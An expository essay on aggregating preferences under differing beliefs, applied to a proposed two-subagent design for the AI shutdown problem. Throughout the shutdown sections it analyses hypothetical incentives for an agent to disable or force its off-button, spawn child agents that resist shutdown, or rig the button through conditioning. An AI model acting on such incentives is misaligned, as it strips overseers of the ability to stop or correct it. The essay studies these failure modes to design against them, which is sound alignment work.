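# Unwanted unanimous choices among subagents with different beliefs

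## Beliefs, goals and unanimous agreement

Preference aggregation is the problem of combining the preferences of a group's members into a single ranking of options for the group. The members may be citizens, experts on a panel, or the parts of one artificial agent. Most economic theory on the problem starts from the rule that if every member prefers one option to another, the group should too. This rule is problematic when members disagree about the options' consequences, because they can then agree on a choice for contradictory reasons.

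*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) gives the example of a proposed bridge between a poor country with old crafts and gentle farming and its fast-growing neighbour. An international organisation is eager to build it, so cost is not an issue. One group of citizens wants the bridge because they expect foreign goods, people and techniques to sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The other group wants it because they think their country is too small to interest the neighbour's businessmen, so the bridge will add a little convenience and leave their valued traditions alone. Everyone therefore wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that the organisation should give this agreement no weight. He calls agreement of this kind spurious unanimity.

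Similar agreements can arise inside a machine. An engineer can build an agent from subagents, each with its own beliefs and goals, and have it act on whatever they all prefer. One proposed design for an AI system that people can switch off works this way, with subagents that make different assumptions about whether anyone will press the off button. Can such an agent respect its subagents' unanimous preferences without letting one of them decide everything or acting on agreements that give it no good reason to act? If not, what narrower rule could replace unanimity, and what would be lost?

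### States, outcomes and acts

People can agree on a choice but disagree on the reasons only if their beliefs and goals are separate. Decision theory separates them with a table. The table below, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, concerns someone about to go on a long walk.

| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
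| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered (utility 5) | dry, encumbered (utility 5) |
| Leave the umbrella | wet (utility 0) | dry, unencumbered (utility 10) |

The columns are *states*, ways the world might be that are outside the walker's control. The entries are *outcomes*, the things the walker cares about. Each row is an *act*. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, defined an act as a function that assigns an outcome (which he called a "consequence") to each state. By this definition, two options that give the same outcome in every state are the same act, even if they differ in other ways.

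The scheme looks too simple for real decisions, and Savage considered two objections on those grounds. His example was a cook with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg, possibly rotten, still in its shell. First, the cook may not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet, in which case the state of the egg does not determine the outcome. Savage answered by using four states instead of two, one for each combination of whether the egg is rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelet. Second, a spoiled omelet may force a further decision about breakfast. The cook should then list longer acts, such as breaking the egg into the bowl and having toast if the omelet is spoiled. An act can therefore be a whole plan, including what an agent will do once it sees the position of a button. Savage admitted that this idea becomes absurd at the limit, where a person would have to choose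 one plan for an entire life, and he could offer no general rule for deciding how small a world to consider.

### Subjective expected utility

The numbers in the table turn it into advice. The probabilities record how strongly the walker believes in each state, and the utilities record how much the walker wants each outcome. Subjective expected utility ranks acts by the average of the utilities, weighted by the probabilities:

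SEU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a(s)), summed over all states s.

Here P(s) is the decision-maker's own probability for state s, a(s) is the outcome of act a in that state, and U is the utility function. Taking the umbrella scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. A second walker with the same tastes who thought the chance of rain was below 0.5 would leave it at home. A walker who agreed about the weather but minded getting wet less might also leave it. If that walker's utilities were 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking dry without it, taking it would score 4 and leaving it 4.4, even though both walkers rank the three outcomes in the same order.

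The ranking of acts depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities, not on the zero point or the unit. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change the ranking. This is a problem for anyone who wants to add up several people's utilities, because nothing in the theory makes 10 on Alice's scale equal to 10 on Bob's.

The word "subjective" refers to the probabilities. Economists use "risk" for situations like roulette, where the probabilities are given, and "uncertainty" for situations like a horse race, where they are not. Savage proved that a person whose preferences among acts obey certain consistency axioms behaves as though applying the formula above, even at the racetrack. The person's preferences determine the probabilities uniquely, and the utilities up to the choice of zero and unit. But Mongin and Pivato (2018)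 point out in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty* that the two cases still differ in an important way, because gamblers at a roulette table all use the same probabilities, while the implicit probabilities of people at a racetrack typically differ.

### The Pareto principle

Suppose that several members each rank acts by subjective expected utility, and call the preference of the whole, formed from theirs, the *aggregate*. The Pareto principle requires the aggregate to agree with the members when they are unanimous, and it comes in several strengths. *Pareto indifference* says that if every member is indifferent between two acts, the aggregate must be too. *Weak Pareto* says that if every member strictly prefers one act to another, the aggregate must too. It is called weak because it requires nothing if even one member is indifferent. *Strong Pareto* includes Pareto indifference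 and adds that if at least one member strictly prefers an act and no member prefers the alternative, the aggregate must strictly prefer that act.

Choosing what every member prefers seems about as safe as a rule for groups can be, because no member would expect to gain from a different choice, given its own beliefs and goals. If members disagree, any choice disappoints someone, so a rule must say whose disappointment counts for more.

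Mongin suspected that the principle gets much of this appeal from related ideas. One is democratic sovereignty, the idea that a government should carry out what its citizens unanimously decide. Voters can elect a candidate unanimously for strategic reasons even though some of them rank that candidate last, and the result is legitimate even though they don't share a preference. Another is the idea that we should choose an option that makes everybody better off. That is a serious moral principle, but it concerns welfare, and people sometimes prefer what is worse for them, as when a smoker would rather not quit. Mongin concluded that a shared preference does not oblige anyone until one knows something about the reasons for it.

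It is unclear how far this applies to subagents. At least for design purposes, a subagent with a stipulated utility function has no welfare apart from that function, so the smoker example is a poor objection to unanimity among subagents. An objection based on their beliefs could still apply, since a designer may have given them false ones.

### Before and after the facts are known

The citizens in Mongin's story agree only while they do not know what the bridge will bring. If it is built and the neighbour's goods and businesses flood in, the modernisers will be delighted and the traditionalists will wish it had never been built. Their preferences over outcomes were opposed all along, and they agreed on the bridge because they expected different outcomes from it.

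Economists call a judgement made before the uncertainty resolves *ex ante* and one made afterwards *ex post*, and each kind has its own Pareto principle. *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2019) sets out a version of both. Its ex ante principle compares whole acts, which each member evaluates with their own probabilities. Its ex post principle compares outcomes one state at a time, so probabilities play no part. In the bridge example, the ex ante principle requires the aggregate to favour building. The ex post principle does not rank the options in the state where the flood comes, because the citizens disagree there.

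Classical welfare economics had little need for the distinction, since its main theorems assumed that buyers and sellers were certain of what they traded and agreed about it. The conflict emerged in work by Starr in 1973 and Hammond in the early 1980s. A group whose members share the same probabilities can satisfy both principles and still rank acts by expected utility, but a group whose members' probabilities differ generally cannot. For an agent that has to act before it learns which state it is in, the ex ante principle is the natural reading of "do what all the subagents prefer", but it is also the principle that disagreement in belief calls into question.

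### The shutdown problem

The design with differing subagents is an attempt to solve the shutdown problem. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024) defines this as the problem of designing an artificial agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. This is trivial for some systems, such as DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, which does not model the possibility of being turned off and cannot prevent it. The problem is harder for an agent that understands its situation and can disable its own off-switch, because most goals are easier to achieve if the agent keeps running.

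Thornley proved three theorems that make the difficulty precise. Under conditions that seem innocuous, an agent that has a preference about whether the button is pressed will try to cause or prevent the press accordingly. An indifferent agent would avoid this problem, but an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference one way or the other. Patience makes the problem worse, because an agent that cares more about later times will give up more now to influence the button later. Soares and colleagues, who posed the problem in 2015, wanted a broader property that they called corrigibility. A corrigible agent also repairs the button, lets people modify its design, and keeps these dispositions when it alters itself or creates new agents.

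### Observing an event and setting it

A designer might hope to remove the incentive to meddle by having an agent, or a part of one, act as though the button's position were already settled. There are two ways to do this, and they lead to different behaviour.

The standard illustration is a barometer example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) credits to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. A drop in air pressure lowers the barometer reading and, shortly afterwards, brings a storm. Someone who sees a low reading should therefore raise their probability of a storm, but someone who forces the needle down with a finger should not, because this doesn't change the air pressure. Statisticians write the probability of a storm after seeing a low reading as P(storm | reading = low), where the bar means "given that one observes", and call this *conditioning*.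 For the probability after forcing the needle down, the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation P(storm | do(reading = low)).

A causal model contains, for each variable, a rule that says how its causes determine it. To compute the effect of do(reading = low), one replaces the rule that connects the reading to the pressure with "reading = low" and leaves every other rule alone. The change can then affect only things that the reading itself causes. The philosopher David Lewis suggested thinking of such a change as a small "miracle". The setting must be independent of the reading's usual causes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* notes, an experimenter who looks at the air pressure and then sets the dial to match, even if they do so freely, leaves the correlation with storms intact. Setting the dial with a randomising device would break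 that correlation.

The gap between the two probabilities can be large enough to reverse a decision. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on one day in five but cannot feel it. On those days she has a 0.9 chance of eating a banana and a 0.9 chance of a migraine. On other days both chances are 0.1. Bananas never cause migraines. The probability of a migraine is about 0.65 given that she eats a banana, because the banana is evidence of the deficiency, and about 0.12 given that she does not. Under both do(banana = eaten) and do(banana = not eaten), it is 0.26. Suppose a banana has a utility of 1 for her and a migraine has a utility of −20. Conditioning then gives expected utilities of roughly −12 for eating the banana and −2.4 for abstaining, so she should abstain. The do-operator gives −4.2 and −5.2, so she should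 eat it.

Like the barometer's reading, a shutdown button's position normally has causes, chiefly the people who decide whether to press it. An agent that conditions on the button being pressed can infer that something led them to press it, while an agent that plans under do(button = pressed) infers nothing about them and assumes its actions can't change the button's position.

Conditioning also allows a kind of manipulation raised in the online discussion of *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, the post that proposed the two-subagent design. An agent that evaluates its plans on the condition that the button stays unpressed could build a device that presses the button whenever one of its projects fails. The project then succeeds in every case where the button stays unpressed, so the agent calculates that the device makes success certain. Evaluating plans under do(button = unpressed) instead cuts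 the link from the device to the button, so building the device does not improve the project's chances.

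## Subagents that assume different button histories

John Wentworth and David Lorell proposed the two-subagent design in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024). They wanted to overcome the obstacles that Soares and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute met in a simplified version of the shutdown problem, and they kept that version nearly unchanged. The agent should respond to the shutdown button without manipulating it, and any agent it builds should do the same.

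The agent takes a first action, then someone presses the button or doesn't, and then the agent looks at the button and takes a second action. Either action can be large, such as creating another agent. Wentworth and Lorell assume they are given two utility functions. The task utility u1 should guide the agent while the button is unpressed, and the shutdown utility u2 should guide it after a press. Nobody knows how to write either function for a real system, but Soares and colleagues also assumed they were given both.

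An agent that follows u1 until the button is pressed and u2 afterwards cares only about u1 at the first step. It might then create helpers that pursue u1 and resist shutdown, or commit itself to plans it can't undo, because this secures more u1 later. The agent therefore has to keep its options open until it knows which utility function will apply.

### A veto for each subagent

The design places two subagents inside the agent. The task subagent maximises u1 and the shutdown subagent maximises u2. They must agree on every action, and if either vetoes, the agent takes a fixed default action instead. They also plan under different assumptions about the button:

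- The task subagent maximises E[u1 | do(button = unpressed), observations].
- The shutdown subagent maximises E[u2 | do(button = pressed), observations].

Here E stands for expected value. Each subagent acts as though, between the two steps, some outside force will set the button to the position for which the designers intended its utility function. These assumptions are the subagents' counterfactual beliefs.

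Wentworth and Lorell assume that the subagents are ideal reasoners who can negotiate and sign binding contracts, and that the default is not the best outcome for either of them. The last assumption can fail if the default is the obvious one, which is to do nothing. A subagent that wants shutdown may be content with that, and it will then veto everything else. The function u2 therefore has to rank some available outcome above doing nothing.

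The veto guarantees only that neither subagent expects to do worse than the default. The negotiation links the design to the Pareto principle. Two capable negotiators have no reason to settle for one plan when both prefer another, so the agent should end up doing what its subagents unanimously prefer, each judging by its own counterfactual beliefs.

### The button contract

A small example makes the negotiation concrete. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from Wentworth and Lorell. Suppose the agent can bring about any of four outcomes at the second step:

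| Outcome | u1 | u2 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10 | 0 |
| Shut down | 0 | 10 |
| Compromise | 6 | 6 |
| Default | 2 | 2 |

The default is to do nothing. An orderly shutdown, in which the agent also stops any machinery it has started, scores higher on u2 than doing nothing. The compromise might be to finish the current job at low power and then stop.

Since the agent sees the button before its second action, it can plan to do different things in the two cases. Such a plan is an act in Savage's sense, with "pressed" and "unpressed" as the states. The *button contract* is the plan to continue if the button is unpressed and shut down if it is pressed. The subagents value it as follows:

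- Task subagent: 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10, because it gives the unpressed state a probability of 1.
- Shutdown subagent: 0 × 0 + 1 × 10 = 10, because it gives the pressed state a probability of 1.

The compromise is worth 6 to each, so both prefer the contract. No plan built from these outcomes is worth more than 10 to either.

Wentworth and Lorell make three claims for the design. The first, which they state with little hedging, is that the subagents will bet all their influence against each other on the button. The task subagent and the shutdown subagent assume opposite button positions, so each gives up control in the case it treats as impossible and receives full control in the case it treats as certain. Once the button's position is known, the subagent that assumed correctly decides the second action.

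The subagents agree only because their beliefs differ. If both assigned the same probability p to a button press, the contract would be worth 10(1 − p) to the task subagent and 10p to the shutdown subagent. The task subagent would prefer it to the compromise only if p were below 0.4, and the shutdown subagent only if p were above 0.6, so no shared probability would make both prefer it.

Whether they bet *all* their influence depends on which version of the Pareto principle their bargaining satisfies. One alternative to the contract is to continue if the button is unpressed and compromise if it is pressed. The shutdown subagent values this plan at 6 and the contract at 10, but the task subagent is indifferent because the two plans differ only in a state that it ignores. Weak Pareto doesn't rank the two plans, but strong Pareto requires the contract because one subagent gains and the other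 expects to lose nothing.

In the discussion under *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, a reader asked whether the design would still work if the subagents were 99.99% sure instead of certain. In the example, the contract still works with much weaker beliefs. If each subagent gives the other's button state a probability of 0.1, the contract is worth 9 to each, which is still better than the compromise. But uncertainty creates a conflict that certainty would avoid, because each subagent now loses some expected value by conceding the case it considers unlikely. Continuing if unpressed and compromising if pressed would be worth 9.6 to the task subagent and 5.4 to the shutdown subagent, so the task subagent has a reason to hold out for it.

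### The first action

The contract settles the second step, but the agent takes its first action before anyone knows the button's position, and that action can affect what happens whether or not the button is pressed. The second claim is that the first action must have at least as high an expected value as the default for both subagents. Wentworth and Lorell infer that the agent will keep its options open. For example, they think the shutdown subagent would "presumably" veto creating a child agent that only maximises u1, because this would presumably do worse than the default on u2.

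In the numerical example, a child that ignores the button and always continues is worth 10 to the task subagent and 0 to the shutdown subagent. The default is worth 2, so the shutdown subagent vetoes the child. A child that carries out the button contract is worth 10 to both, so neither vetoes it. The shutdown subagent would still accept a child that maximised u1 if it did no harm as measured by u2, and Wentworth and Lorell find this reasonable.

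One reader worried that the veto would also block ordinary investment. Suppose that without a shutdown the default yields 0 at every step, while investing yields −1 at the first step and 10 at every later one. The shutdown subagent is sure that shutdown will come before any returns, so it seems to face a choice between −1 and 0. Someone pointed out in reply that these numbers measure u1, while the shutdown subagent cares about u2, which may rank the options differently. This answers the objection as stated, but whether the veto blocks investment still depends on how u2 is designed. If u2 even slightly penalises the resources an investment consumes, the shutdown subagent will want something in exchange for its consent.

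The terms of such exchanges depend on bargaining power. Wentworth and Lorell would give most of it to the task subagent, so that people can see what the system does when it mostly pursues u1. Another reader doubted that anyone could allocate power that way while both subagents hold a veto, since either could demand an equal share and threaten to block everything until it got one. The second claim holds however the subagents divide the gains, because it sets only a minimum for each side, but the agent's usefulness depends on the division.

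### No reason to touch the button

The third claim is that the agent will not try to manipulate the button, because both subagents act as though nothing in the world affects its position. Wentworth and Lorell say they are least confident in this claim.

In the example, suppose the operators will in fact press the button with probability 0.3, and disabling it lowers u1 by 1. An agent with ordinary beliefs that cared only about u1 would disable the button, because it would expect 10 − 1 = 9 from the contract if it did and 0.7 × 10 = 7 if it left the button alone. The task subagent expects 9 from disabling the button and 10 from leaving it alone. Similarly, suppose forcing a press lowers u2 by 1. A u2-maximiser with ordinary beliefs would expect 9 from forcing a press and 3 from waiting, but the shutdown subagent expects 9 from forcing a press and 10 from waiting. Neither subagent will accept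 any loss of utility to influence the button.

An earlier design by Jessica Taylor, described in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, illustrates the same argument with a physical mechanism. A hidden three-sided die has a very small chance of activating a mechanism that holds the button up, and an equally small chance of activating one that pushes it down. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent cares only about the two rare cases. Applying force to the button makes no difference in either case, so the agent has no reason to push or guard it. It will gather resources before the moment of the press and postpone important decisions until afterwards, when it knows which goal applies.

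Apart from a constant factor, Taylor's agent maximises

q × E[u1 | do(button = unpressed)] + (1 − q) × E[u2 | do(button = pressed)],

where the designer chooses q between 0 and 1. These are the two subagents' expectations, added together inside a single agent without a veto. With q = 0.5, this agent also values the button contract at 10 and chooses it over the compromise. But suppose it could build a child that ignored the button and achieved 30 on u1 and 0 on u2. The sum would then be 15, and the agent would build the child. The shutdown subagent would veto it, since 0 is still less than 2. A sum also requires a common scale for u1 and u2, which expected utility theory doesn't supply, while a veto only requires each subagent to compare options on its own scale.

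Wentworth and Lorell are unsure of the third claim because an outsider with ordinary beliefs about the button could offer the subagents bets that might give them a stake in its position. Taylor had already found that her agent would accept bad bets of this sort. A reader raised a different challenge, describing a lottery in which both subagents seemed to gain from a plan to control the button after a win. But the reader had calculated with ordinary conditioning, and withdrew the example when someone pointed out that under the do-operator neither subagent expects any control over the button.

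The argument removes a motive for interfering with the button, but Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the design doesn't make the agent maintain the button or protect the people who might press it. The subagents do care about reading the button correctly, because their contract depends on it. If the agent's sensor misread the button 5% of the time, the contract in the example would be worth 9.5 to each subagent instead of 10, so both would support repairs that took less than 0.5 from each of them.

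*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) changes the requirement itself, replacing the button with requests to shut down in specified circumstances. It keeps the rule against preventing such requests but drops the rule against causing them, because it may be good for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. By this standard, the shutdown subagent doesn't need to be indifferent to causing a press.

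### More than one chance to press

The basic design covers a single opportunity to press the button. Real operators would want to be able to stop the agent at any time. Wentworth and Lorell therefore suggest one subagent for each time at which the first press could come, plus one for the possibility that it never comes:

- Subagent ∞ maximises E[u1 | do(button unpressed at every time), observations].
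- Subagent T maximises E[u2 | do(button unpressed before T and pressed at T), observations].

Each subagent assumes a complete *button history*, a record of when, if ever, the first press occurs. With three chances to press, there are four subagents (1, 2, 3 and ∞). If the first chance passes without a press, subagent 1's assumption is false. If the button is then pressed at the second chance, subagent 2 takes control, and the assumptions of subagents 3 and ∞ are false too. All the numbered subagents share the utility function u2 and differ only in when they believe the first press occurs.

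Wentworth and Lorell say that the arguments for the basic design carry over, but they don't work through the details. Before any press, every subagent whose history is still possible has a veto, so each action must do at least as well as the default for all of them. An agent that runs for a thousand steps starts with 1,001 such subagents.

The same method could in principle apply to any way people instruct an agent. Each possible sequence of instructions would have its own subagent, with its own utility function, that assumes this sequence will arrive. Twenty chances for a first press require 21 subagents, but twenty free choices between two instructions require 2²⁰, more than a million. A reader of *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* objected that with so many subagents able to veto a plan, at least one almost always would. If each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of blocking a plan,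 21 subagents would block it about 2% of the time and a million would block it practically always.

The assumption that the subagents' vetoes are independent is questionable. Another reader replied that subagents with neighbouring press times become more alike as their number grows, so their vetoes should tend to coincide. The objector accepted that this might work for press times, but didn't accept it for instructions as different as building a power plant and baking a cake. The reader who defended the design also suspected that, in continuous time, it would lose its guarantee against manipulation unless each subagent believed that the button could be pressed only at its own exact moment.

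Wentworth and Lorell connected the general version to a broader hypothesis that the parts of any agent must be somewhat corrigible towards one another or the agent will end up fighting itself. In January 2025, they pursued a related idea without the button subagents in *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, which compares the parts of an agent to chefs in a restaurant kitchen. A chef who bakes a cake for the restaurant's sake avoids using up the eggs that a colleague needs and leaves the remaining eggs where others can find them. The chefs cooperate because they serve a common goal, whereas the button subagents cooperate because each expects to win a bet.

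### Why the beliefs never converge

People who disagree about a horse race usually give every horse some chance, and new evidence tends to bring their estimates closer. Suppose two observers give a button press probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. They then see an operator reach towards the button, which is twenty times as likely if a press is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, their probabilities rise to about 0.69 and 0.99. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises them to about 0.98 and 0.9997, so they nearly agree.

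The button subagents start with probabilities of 0 and 1 that the button is pressed, and Bayes' rule can't change either. The do-operator makes these beliefs even more rigid because it cuts the link between the human operator and the button. The task subagent can see the operator's hand and correctly infer that the operator intends to press the button, but it can't infer anything about the button from this, so it plans for a world in which the operator pushes down on the button and it stays up. More information can't fix this, because the designer chose the assumption for its effect on behaviour, not because any evidence supported it.

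Before the press, the subagents can still agree about everything except the button and its effects. If they use the same causal model and receive the same observations, they give the same probability to rain tomorrow, or to the operator having slept badly, because setting a variable changes only the probabilities of things that the variable causes.

When the button's position becomes visible, one subagent observes something it had treated as impossible. Bayes' rule can't tell it how to update, because that would require dividing by zero. The contract limits the damage by taking control away from that subagent at this point. A reader of *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* still found it unclear how a subagent could keep operating in a world that contradicts its beliefs. The reply was that every agent that plans with the do-operator has this peculiarity, and that the do-operator is partly a feature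 of how the agent plans rather than an actual belief. A subagent could then have an accurate picture of the operators and the button, and set it aside only when ranking plans.

This distinction matters to an engineer but makes little difference to the theory of aggregation. Savage's method infers a decision-maker's probabilities from its preferences among acts. The task subagent is indifferent between any two plans that differ only in what happens after a press, so by this method its probability of a press is 0, whatever else its internal model contains.

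The probability that the whole agent gives to a press is less clear. One reader complained that the design gives no coherent probability, since one subagent assigns 0 and the other assigns 1. Another reader argued that the two subagents together violate independence, one of the axioms behind expected utility theory. A reply to this second reader suggested that the subagents should still combine into some kind of expected-utility maximiser, whose probability for the button would mostly reflect their relative bargaining power. The number q in Taylor's formula already works this way, because it takes the place of a probability that the button stays unpressed, but the designer can set it without knowing anything about the operators. However, the reply depends on an argument from a different setting, and subagents whose beliefs differ this much may not combine into an expected-utility maximiser.

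## Harsanyi's theorem: combining goals when beliefs are shared

If a group's members agree on the probabilities, they can combine into a single expected-utility maximiser, but only by adding up their utilities with fixed weights. Harsanyi (1955) proved this for a society of individuals in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, and the same mathematics applies to subagents.

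The theorem concerns lotteries, which give each outcome a probability that everyone evaluating the lottery uses. An act becomes a lottery when the members agree on the probabilities of the states. For example, if both button subagents thought the button had a 50% chance of being pressed, the button contract would be an even chance of "continue" and "shut down" for both of them.

Suppose that each of n members ranks lotteries by the expected value of its own utility function, u1 to un. The whole ranks them by the expected value of a utility function W, and it satisfies Pareto indifference: whenever every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the whole. Then there are fixed numbers k1, …, kn and c such that, for every lottery p,

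W(p) = k1 × u1(p) + … + kn × un(p) + c.

Here u1(p) is member 1's expected utility from p, and likewise for the other members. The numbers k1 to kn are the weights. The constant c adds the same amount to every option, so it doesn't affect choices.

### Why the whole has to add

The proof is easiest to follow as a picture in which each lottery is a point whose coordinates are its expected utilities for the members. In the button example, "continue" is at (10, 0), "shut down" at (0, 10), the compromise at (6, 6) and the default at (2, 2).

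A lottery that leads to one point with probability t and to another with probability 1 − t lies on the straight line between them, because expected utility is an average. The achievable points therefore form a *convex* set, meaning that it contains the whole line between any two of its points. In the example, the set is a four-sided figure with the four outcomes at its corners.

We can picture the whole's value for each lottery as a height above that lottery's point. Every member is indifferent between two lotteries at the same point, so by Pareto indifference the two have the same height. The whole also maximises expected utility, so the height of a mixture is the average of its parts' heights, weighted by their probabilities. The heights therefore form a surface that is straight along every line, so it is flat. Its height is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, as the theorem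 states. De Meyer and Mongin (1995), in *A note on affine aggregation*, proved this result for any functions whose joint values fill a convex set.

In the example, an even chance of "continue" and "shut down" gives the subagents expected utilities of (5, 5), and so does a lottery that gives the compromise with probability 0.75 and the default otherwise. The whole must therefore value the two lotteries equally. If it assigns a utility of 7 to "continue", 3 to "shut down" and 2 to the default, the first lottery is worth 5. The second must also be worth 5, so the compromise must have a utility of exactly 6.

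A whole that broke this rule could oppose all its members. If it valued the compromise at 4 instead of 6, it would prefer the even chance, worth 5, although both subagents prefer the compromise. The online essay *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies this to AI, arguing that a system that combines many people's preferences by any method other than adding normalised utilities can make a choice that is bad for everyone. Nascimento (2025) showed in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that if the Pareto conditions fail by no more than a fixed margin, the whole's utility still stays within half that margin of a weighted sum.

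Adding up the members' utilities also makes the whole indifferent to how their outcomes are correlated. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, illustrate this with Ann, who likes apples, and Bob, who likes strawberries. Both dislike coconuts. One lottery has equal chances of giving both their favourite or giving both a coconut. Another gives one of them their favourite and the other a coconut, with a coin toss deciding who gets which. Each person has an even chance of getting their favourite in both lotteries, so Pareto indifference requires the whole to be indifferent between them, even if the unequal results of the second look unfair. Critics who object to the inequality can reject the Pareto principle for lotteries and keep it for outcomes that are certain.

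Gustafsson and Kowalczyk base a proof on this comparison. The proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur alongside any outcome for Bob, which Harsanyi also relied on but did not state until 1992. This assumption can fail for subagents inside one machine because they share a single world. In the button example, no outcome gives both subagents 10. The flat-surface picture does not need this assumption.

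### Which weights are possible

Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights. A whole that maximised −u1 − u2 would respect every shared indifference and still want the opposite of whatever both subagents wanted. De Meyer and Mongin worked out what each stronger condition adds:

| Condition on the whole | Weights |
|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | any numbers |
| If every member finds p at least as good as q, so does the whole | none negative |
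| Weak Pareto, when all members strictly prefer some lottery to some other | none negative, at least one positive |
| Strong Pareto | all positive |

Weak Pareto needs the extra proviso because two members with exactly opposite goals never both strictly prefer one option to another. In that case the principle requires nothing of the whole, which could pursue a third goal that neither member cares about. The button subagents meet the proviso because both prefer the compromise to the default.

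Weak Pareto still allows a weight of 1 on u1 and 0 on u2. The whole would then copy the task subagent's utilities, so a dictatorship is possible even when everyone shares beliefs. Strong Pareto rules this out by requiring both weights to be positive, but the designer can make either weight as small as they like. Harsanyi's 1955 proof used only Pareto indifference, and he suggested the strong version in a footnote.

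### The button example with shared beliefs

Let both subagents, and the whole, give a press a probability of one half. Let k be the weight on u1 and 1 − k the weight on u2. The plans then have these values:

| Plan | Task subagent | Shutdown subagent | The whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 10 | 0 | 10k |
| Always shut down | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − k) |
| Compromise | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Button contract | 5 | 5 | 5 |
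| Default | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The contract was worth 10 to each subagent under their counterfactual beliefs, but is now worth only 5 to each. Both subagents prefer the compromise, and so does the whole agent, whatever weight it gives each of them.

The whole agent does not always prefer the compromise. Moving from the compromise to "continue" gains 4 on u1 and loses 6 on u2, so the agent prefers to continue if 4k > 6(1 − k), or k > 0.6. Similarly, it always shuts down if k < 0.4. With a weight of 0.7 on u1, continuing is worth 7, and the agent continues even after someone presses the button. The Pareto principle allows this because the task subagent prefers it, but the shutdown subagent's veto would prevent it.

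No other shared probability would make the whole respond to the button. If p is the probability of a press, the whole values the contract at (1 − p) × 10k + p × 10(1 − k). This is an average of its values for continuing and shutting down, so it can't be higher than both. The four outcomes are the same whether or not anyone has pressed the button, and a whole with fixed weights ranks them the same way in both cases. To behave differently, it would have to change its weights when it saw the button.

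Wentworth and Lorell propose giving the task subagent most of the bargaining power. If the subagents shared beliefs and bargaining power worked like a fixed weight, this would produce an agent that ignores its off-switch. Their design avoids this only because its subagents have vetoes and assume different things about the button.

### What the weights mean

The threshold of 0.6 depends on the scales of u1 and u2. Multiplying every value of u1 by 10 leaves the task subagent's preferences unchanged, but the whole then chooses to continue at any weight above about 0.13. A weight therefore has no meaning until someone fixes the scales, and the theorem provides neither the scales nor the weights.

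One common remedy, which Mongin and Pivato mention, is to rescale each member's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then add them. In the button example, the compromise scores 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and "shut down" scores 0 + 1 = 1. But suppose the agent discovers another outcome worth 30 on u1 and 0 on u2. Rescaling u1 to include this outcome lowers the compromise's score to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, while "shut down" stays at 1. The whole now prefers "shut down" to the compromise, although neither option has changed. A designer who rescales this way has made a substantive decision about how much each member's goals count.

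Even with fixed scales, more than one set of weights may produce the same ranking. In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato states that the weights are unique, apart from a common factor, if for each member there are two lotteries between which only that member has a preference. The two button subagents satisfy this condition. For example, the task subagent prefers the compromise, at (6, 6), to a lottery at (4, 6) that continues with probability 0.4 and shuts down otherwise, while the shutdown subagent is indifferent. In the version with many chances to press, however, all the numbered subagents share u2. If they also shared their beliefs, they would have identical preferences, and only the total of their weights would matter.

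A designer who is unsure how to write u1 or u2 might give a subagent several candidate functions and have it reserve judgement whenever they disagree. The additive form still holds. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) allowed both the members and the whole to have several utility functions. They required that if no member finds one lottery at least as good as another, the whole must not either. As long as all the candidate functions agree on how to rank at least one pair of outcomes, the whole's set of utility functions must then include a weighted sum for every combination of the members' candidates. The usual Pareto principle lets the whole leave out some combinations.

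### Does the theorem support utilitarianism?

Harsanyi thought he had found a new foundation for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. The economist Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics but called the result "primarily a representation theorem". He argued that the utilities in the formula represent how people choose between lotteries and need not measure how well their lives go.

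The difference between utility and well-being can change which outcome ranks best. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider people whose utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 units and another with none have a total of about 3.2. The equal outcome therefore ranks higher under the theorem, but a utilitarian would be indifferent because both outcomes contain 10 units of well-being.

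The economist John Weymark added that even the sum is partly a matter of convention. The cube of a person's expected utility ranks lotteries in the same order as the expected utility, so it represents the same preferences. If we use these cubes to represent the members' preferences, the whole's utility is no longer a weighted sum of the members' numbers.

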